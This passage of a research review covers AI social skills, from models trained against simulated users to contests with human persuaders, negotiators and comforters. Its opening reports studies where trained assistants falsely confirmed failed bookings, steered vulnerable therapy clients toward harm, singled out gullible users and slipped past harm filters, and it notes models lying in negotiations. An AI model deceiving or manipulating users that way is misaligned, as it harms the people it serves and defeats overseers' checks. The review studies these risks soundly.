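The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little to improve the therapy conversations, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often did not flag the manipulative models.

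The pattern also appeared in Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters. A related experiment by El and Zou a year later found much smaller effects in the same direction. It isn't a replication, since its models wrote single messages to an audience and couldn't adapt to one person.

The simulated users in the 2024 study rewarded harmful answers because the researchers had set them up that way. The study shows that models learn to exploit such a weakness in training, even when it is rare, but it doesn't measure how many people have it. Williams and colleagues call one of their four settings unrealistic and argue that a small vulnerable minority is enough to cause concern. They didn't test real users because of the cost and the ethical problems. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which models trained on human ratings learned to mislead real people about the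 answers to factual and coding questions.

### Errors in the simulator and weaknesses in people

A system can earn an undeserved reward during training by exploiting either an error in the simulator, as the ultimatum proposer did by offering 1, or a human weakness that the simulator reproduces correctly. The difference shows only when the system interacts with real people, and sometimes not until later.

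| What the system learned | Simulated people | Real people at the time | Real people afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| To repeat a demand in different words, as in the bargaining study by Lewis and colleagues | Give in | Often refuse to deal | Have no deal to regret |
| To say that a failed booking succeeded | Approve | Would probably approve | Would have no ticket |
| To describe a product more clearly | Buy it | Buy it | Are satisfied |

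If the system exploits an error in the simulated people, it does worse with real people than it did in training, which hurts the developer. Exploiting a weakness that real people also have hurts the users instead, while the developer's measured results look good.

A more accurate simulator would fix only the first problem. A perfectly simulated trusting customer would believe a false confirmation, just as the real customer would. More realism might make the second problem worse, since a model could then learn which lies real people fall for. Fixing the second problem requires a reward given after the person has found out what happened. For example, a developer could tell the simulated customer that there was no ticket before asking for a rating. But chat records rarely show how people felt a week later, so the simulator would have little data to base that rating on.

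Researchers could separate the two problems in sales by taking a pitch with an invented detail, deleting only that detail, and having simulated and real customers choose between the two versions. If only the simulated customers prefer the invention, the model has exploited an error in the simulation. If real customers prefer it too, the researchers could tell them the truth and offer refunds. Many refund requests would indicate that the model had found a real human weakness.

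Researchers could test the bookings in a similar way. People would use an assistant to reserve something of small value, rate the assistant at once, and rate it again after learning whether the reservation existed. The researchers would compensate them for any loss. Encouraging drug use is too dangerous to test this way, so evidence about the most harmful behaviour will have to come from milder versions.

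Researchers could get a third kind of evidence by varying the simulator. They could repeat the comparison by Suh and colleagues with the simulated user's approval as the reward, and count deceptive messages. If deception becomes rarer as the simulators get closer to real users, most of it was exploiting errors in the simulators. If it persists with the best simulators, it is more likely to work on people.

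Targeting is the hardest to detect. If 2% of people were vulnerable, a study with 283 participants would include about six such people, and the overall win rate would hardly change if the assistant misled all six. A better check is to send the assistant the same request many times, changing only what it is told about the user, and see whether its advice changes. Williams and colleagues ran this check with two nearly identical therapy clients. The model encouraged the one it took to be gullible and gave proper advice to the other.

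## AI and skilled humans compared on real people

The studies of training against simulated people did not compare the assistants with skilled humans. Other researchers have made that comparison with general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT. In text-based persuasion, the models already beat experts. In bargaining and emotional support, the results depend on the task and the people involved. For some other social skills, no one has made a proper comparison.

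### Persuasion against experts

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments comparing AI systems with canvassers and champion debaters, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

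Some of the human persuaders had finished in the top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The table shows how many points each group moved opinions, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points.

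| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions, check how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written instead. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 points, which could be due to chance. None of the 275 people who tried to persuade others in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

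In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after a text chat with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude by 21.3 pence. Claude's lead was 14.7 pence, revised from the 10.8 pence that Import AI reported from the paper's first version. Canvassers presumably do most of their work by talking, so typing may have put them at a disadvantage.

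When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

### How much of the lead is speed and volume

The AI wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore also tested an AI limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points.

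The AI still had a small advantage in that comparison. Its conversations averaged 6.4 turns and the coached debaters' averaged 4.7, so it wrote about 350 words per conversation and they wrote about 280. On the other hand, its instructions were to persuade by supplying information, and another approach might suit short messages better. The researchers also changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

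Hackenburg and colleagues think that the number of checkable factual claims explains most of the AI's advantage. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. But coached debaters tied with an AI that made 12 claims, even though they made fewer than five per conversation after coaching added 1.6, a 54% increase. The debaters apparently persuaded people more per claim, so the number of claims can't be the whole explanation.

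The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false.

An older model did less well in a more formal contest. Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *This House Debates AI*, entered Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced debaters. Five people rated each debate without knowing who the debaters were. Llama won 51.2% of its debates, indistinguishable from an even record, and ranked sixth of 21 on average score. It generally scored higher than people for presentation, such as clarity and confidence, but about the same for evidence, originality and how convincing it was. The raters were watching a debate between two other parties, so the result isn't directly comparable with results from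 studies where the model tries to persuade the person it is talking to.

### Persuading someone without finding out what they think

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game that requires a persuader to ask about another person's concerns before making a pitch. The persuader tries to get this person, the *target*, to choose one of three policy proposals. Nine facts describe the proposals' effects. The persuader knows all nine, and the target is missing four of them.

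In one game about AI policy, the persuader wants proposal A and the target starts out preferring C. The target will switch to A on learning that A speeds up AI development and that C weakens safety. But a target who also learns that B speeds up development and raises public trust will choose B. The persuader therefore has to reveal two of the missing facts and keep quiet about the other two. Someone who reveals $n$ facts at random, possibly repeating some, succeeds with probability

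$$P = \left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^n\left[1 - 2\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^n + \left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^n\right]$$

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance of then revealing both useful ones. The highest result is 7.5%, at $n=6$.

The persuader can see what the target knows and values in the REVEALED condition, but has to ask or work it out in the HIDDEN condition. The researchers compared OpenAI's o3 with people in three experiments. In the first, the target was a program that answered questions honestly, volunteered nothing and responded only to relevant facts. In the second, people played the target with values the researchers assigned. In the third, people acted on their own values, which the researchers had estimated with a survey.

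| Target | Condition | o3 succeeded | People succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | HIDDEN | 6% | 29% |
| Program | REVEALED | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | HIDDEN | 51% | 34% |
| People with assigned values | REVEALED | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | HIDDEN | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own values | REVEALED | 94% | 54% |

o3 did no better than chance when paired with the program in the HIDDEN condition. It asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts per game, while people asked 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts. So o3 tended to reveal too much before it had gathered enough information, although Moore and colleagues note that an unusually unhelpful partner may also have put it at a disadvantage.

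The same habit worked against human targets. When people had assigned values in the HIDDEN condition, o3 succeeded in 51% of its games, even though it asked a question in fewer than half of them. Given the same facts, the program would have agreed in only 2% of those games. People volunteered information, and they sometimes went along with the persuader when two proposals looked equally good to them. They almost never made a worse choice than the program would have.

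When people's own beliefs were at stake, o3 clearly beat human persuaders only if it could see what the target valued (the REVEALED condition). Its lead in the HIDDEN condition could easily be due to chance. The 94% figure comes from only 18 games, because the researchers dropped 224 of the 422 games because the target's first choice didn't fit the survey answers. The lead in the REVEALED condition remained when they relaxed that rule. o3 dates from April 2025, and newer models may be better at asking what the target values before trying to persuade them.

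### Bargaining with business students

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, had students at an elite American business school negotiate with GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. In negotiations over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of what the two sides together gained by reaching a deal instead of walking away. But the students were always the sellers, so part of GPT-5's advantage may come from being the buyer.

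In a job negotiation over several terms, the researchers assigned the roles at random. The students, who had just had extra teaching on this kind of deal, took 53.8% of the gain, which is not a significant lead over GPT-5. GPT-5 had help here from instructions that made it track the other side's preferences and plan each round.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much two negotiators gained together in a similar job deal. Pairs of students reached 87.4% of the best possible total, two copies of GPT-5 reached 96.0%, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.0%. Copies of a model may predict each other easily, as they do in Hanabi, so GPT-5 might do less well with a human partner.

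A larger share of the gain isn't always a sign of a better negotiator. In games between models, judge models found lies in 33.9% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 11.3% for Grok 4. Models tended to take a larger share when they lied more or had a worse reputation than their opponents. A bad reputation had no consequences for them in these one-off negotiations.

Other negotiation studies show smaller differences. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which human groups and AI groups gained about the same in total, although people made more demanding offers and had more offers rejected. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), groups whose members could let an AI negotiate for them gained somewhat more than groups without AI, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

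Mediation looks more promising. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites the Habermas Machine, an AI system that collected the private opinions of people who disagreed and drafted statements they could all accept. People preferred its statements to a human mediator's.

### Detecting and telling lies

Machines are better than people at spotting lies in text, mainly because people, including professionals, often do no better than chance. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 25 years of research and found that automated methods averaged 74.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

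Large language models have not raised that figure, and people who score statements with a structured method get about 70% right. The evidence is also poor, because only 12% of the research reports used statements the researchers could fully verify, and many of the tests involved fake reviews. According to *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), few studies have tested general AI systems as lie detectors. One that did found accuracy barely above chance for hotel reviews and nearly 80% for statements from real trials. Tests on finished text also leave out a person's ability to ask another question when they suspect a lie.

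Games with hidden roles can test both lying and detecting lies, but the comparisons with people are indirect. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) had GPT-4o play 35 games of Mafia, a version of Werewolf, against itself. They then had another model read the transcripts of those games and of 28 games between people. The second model identified at least one of the two mafia members in 52% of the AI games and 59% of the human ones. Random guessing would have scored 38% and 40%, respectively.

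Kao and colleagues conclude that the AI players deceive better than people, but the AI games hardly resemble the human ones. The AI players wrote 110 words per message, compared with six for people. The judge was also a model, and no person had to decide whether to believe an AI. *CaM-Wolf* (2026) put one person in each game of Werewolf with four AI players, but used the results to rank AI systems against each other. Cicero's place in the top 10% of a Diplomacy league is still better evidence about deceiving and trusting people in a game, although most of its advantage was tactical.

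### Comforting people

AI-written messages of support get high ratings. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026) reviewed 15 comparisons of chatbots' and professionals' replies to patients. The chatbots' replies were rated more empathetic in 13, and human dermatologists' replies in the other two. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), which was about verbal harassment, people felt about 0.8 standard deviations more heard after reading an AI's reply than a human expert's. They also felt better able to cope.

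Part of the gap may come from how people write. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, had 968 people try to comfort a language model that described realistic troubles. Participants reported feeling empathy but often failed to put it into words, and personal feedback from an AI coach helped them do so. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) found that the models' own replies follow a standard pattern, so they are less personal than they seem.

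The AI's lead shrinks when people know who is answering. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather talk about a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. They then randomly assigned each person a partner, told them which it was, and had them chat for five minutes. Among people who had chosen an AI, those who got one rated the conversation clearly higher than those who got a human. Among people who had chosen a human, the AI was no better than a human on empathy, enjoyment or the wish to continue, though people were somewhat more satisfied with it.

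A judge model rated the AI's messages equally empathetic in both groups, so the difference came from the people receiving them. The human listeners were other study participants with no special training. The experiment therefore doesn't show how AI compares with a good friend or a therapist.

People are still better than AI at developing a private shorthand with a human partner. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), partners repeatedly described things to each other and could shorten their descriptions as they went along. Pairs of people did this, as did pairs of GPT-5 copies, but mixed pairs did not. Instructing GPT-5 to write short, humanlike descriptions made its turns shorter and more accurate, but people still rated human partners higher on every question.

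### Whether practice was the cause

None of these contests shows that self-play or simulated users produced the models' skill. Hackenburg and colleagues used models that companies had already released, and instructed these models to persuade by giving information. The researchers describe the instructions but not how the companies trained the models.

The companies say in general terms that they use human feedback and reinforcement learning, but they don't publish a full list of training tasks, so an outsider can't tell whether Claude or GPT-5 has practised on simulated customers. After OpenAI released o3, Brown said that language models did not yet have a self-play stage, which suggests that o3 out-persuaded people without one. His remark doesn't rule out practice with simulated users, or self-play in later models.

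Speed and volume are the best-supported explanation, because researchers tested them by restricting the same AI systems. But an AI limited to slow, brief responses still matched champion debaters who had prepared for weeks, probably because of its general ability, including a very wide knowledge of facts and arguments. The negotiation results also fit this. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 80.0% to 90.3% of the possible joint gain when Zhu and colleagues added instructions to track preferences and plan ahead. It needed no further training, so it had probably lacked organisation more than social experience.

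*Preference training*, in which companies adjust a model towards answers that human raters like, may also have contributed. It gives the model some training on people's reactions, though usually to a single answer rather than a whole conversation. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 may have learned to associate long, informative answers with reward. The standard pattern in empathetic replies could have a similar origin. To check, researchers would have to enter the same model in these contests before and after preference training.

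The persuasion results are evidence against the view that AI would stay socially clumsy for lack of practice with people. They also weaken the case that a model needs self-play to become persuasive. Practice might help more with o3's failure in the HIDDEN condition, where the benefit of asking a question comes only several messages later. The program that played the target takes little compute, so a model could play thousands of games against it. The trained model and an untrained copy could then each try to persuade human targets. If the trained model asked more questions and persuaded more people than the copy, the improvement would be due to practice.

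Training a model directly on persuasion would require records of what changed real people's minds. Hackenburg and colleagues have such records, but the UK AI Security Institute, which supported the work, does not allow them to share most of the transcripts. One reason is that transcripts labelled with each person's change of opinion could be used to train more persuasive models.

### What the contests leave out

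Nearly all of these conversations were short text exchanges between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that doctors and friends persuade people who already trust them, and that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the experts they tested. Speech could favour people or AI, since it slows down a system that relies on saying a lot but also lets it react to tone of voice.

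There is also hardly any data on the skill of knowing a particular person well. In *Who are you?* (2026), an AI and a friend of the same man each tried to pass as him in conversation. The AI was more convincing in seven rounds out of ten, which could easily happen by chance. Passing as someone is also easier to score than other parts of knowing them, such as knowing when to leave them alone.

No contest here followed an AI and a skilled human for a year as each tried to win back someone's trust, hold a team together or support a grieving person. Shi and colleagues did follow 981 people who talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. When the conversations were about personal matters, people's preferences shifted from talking to humans towards talking to AI. That could mean that the AI was good company, or that people were losing the habit of calling their friends.
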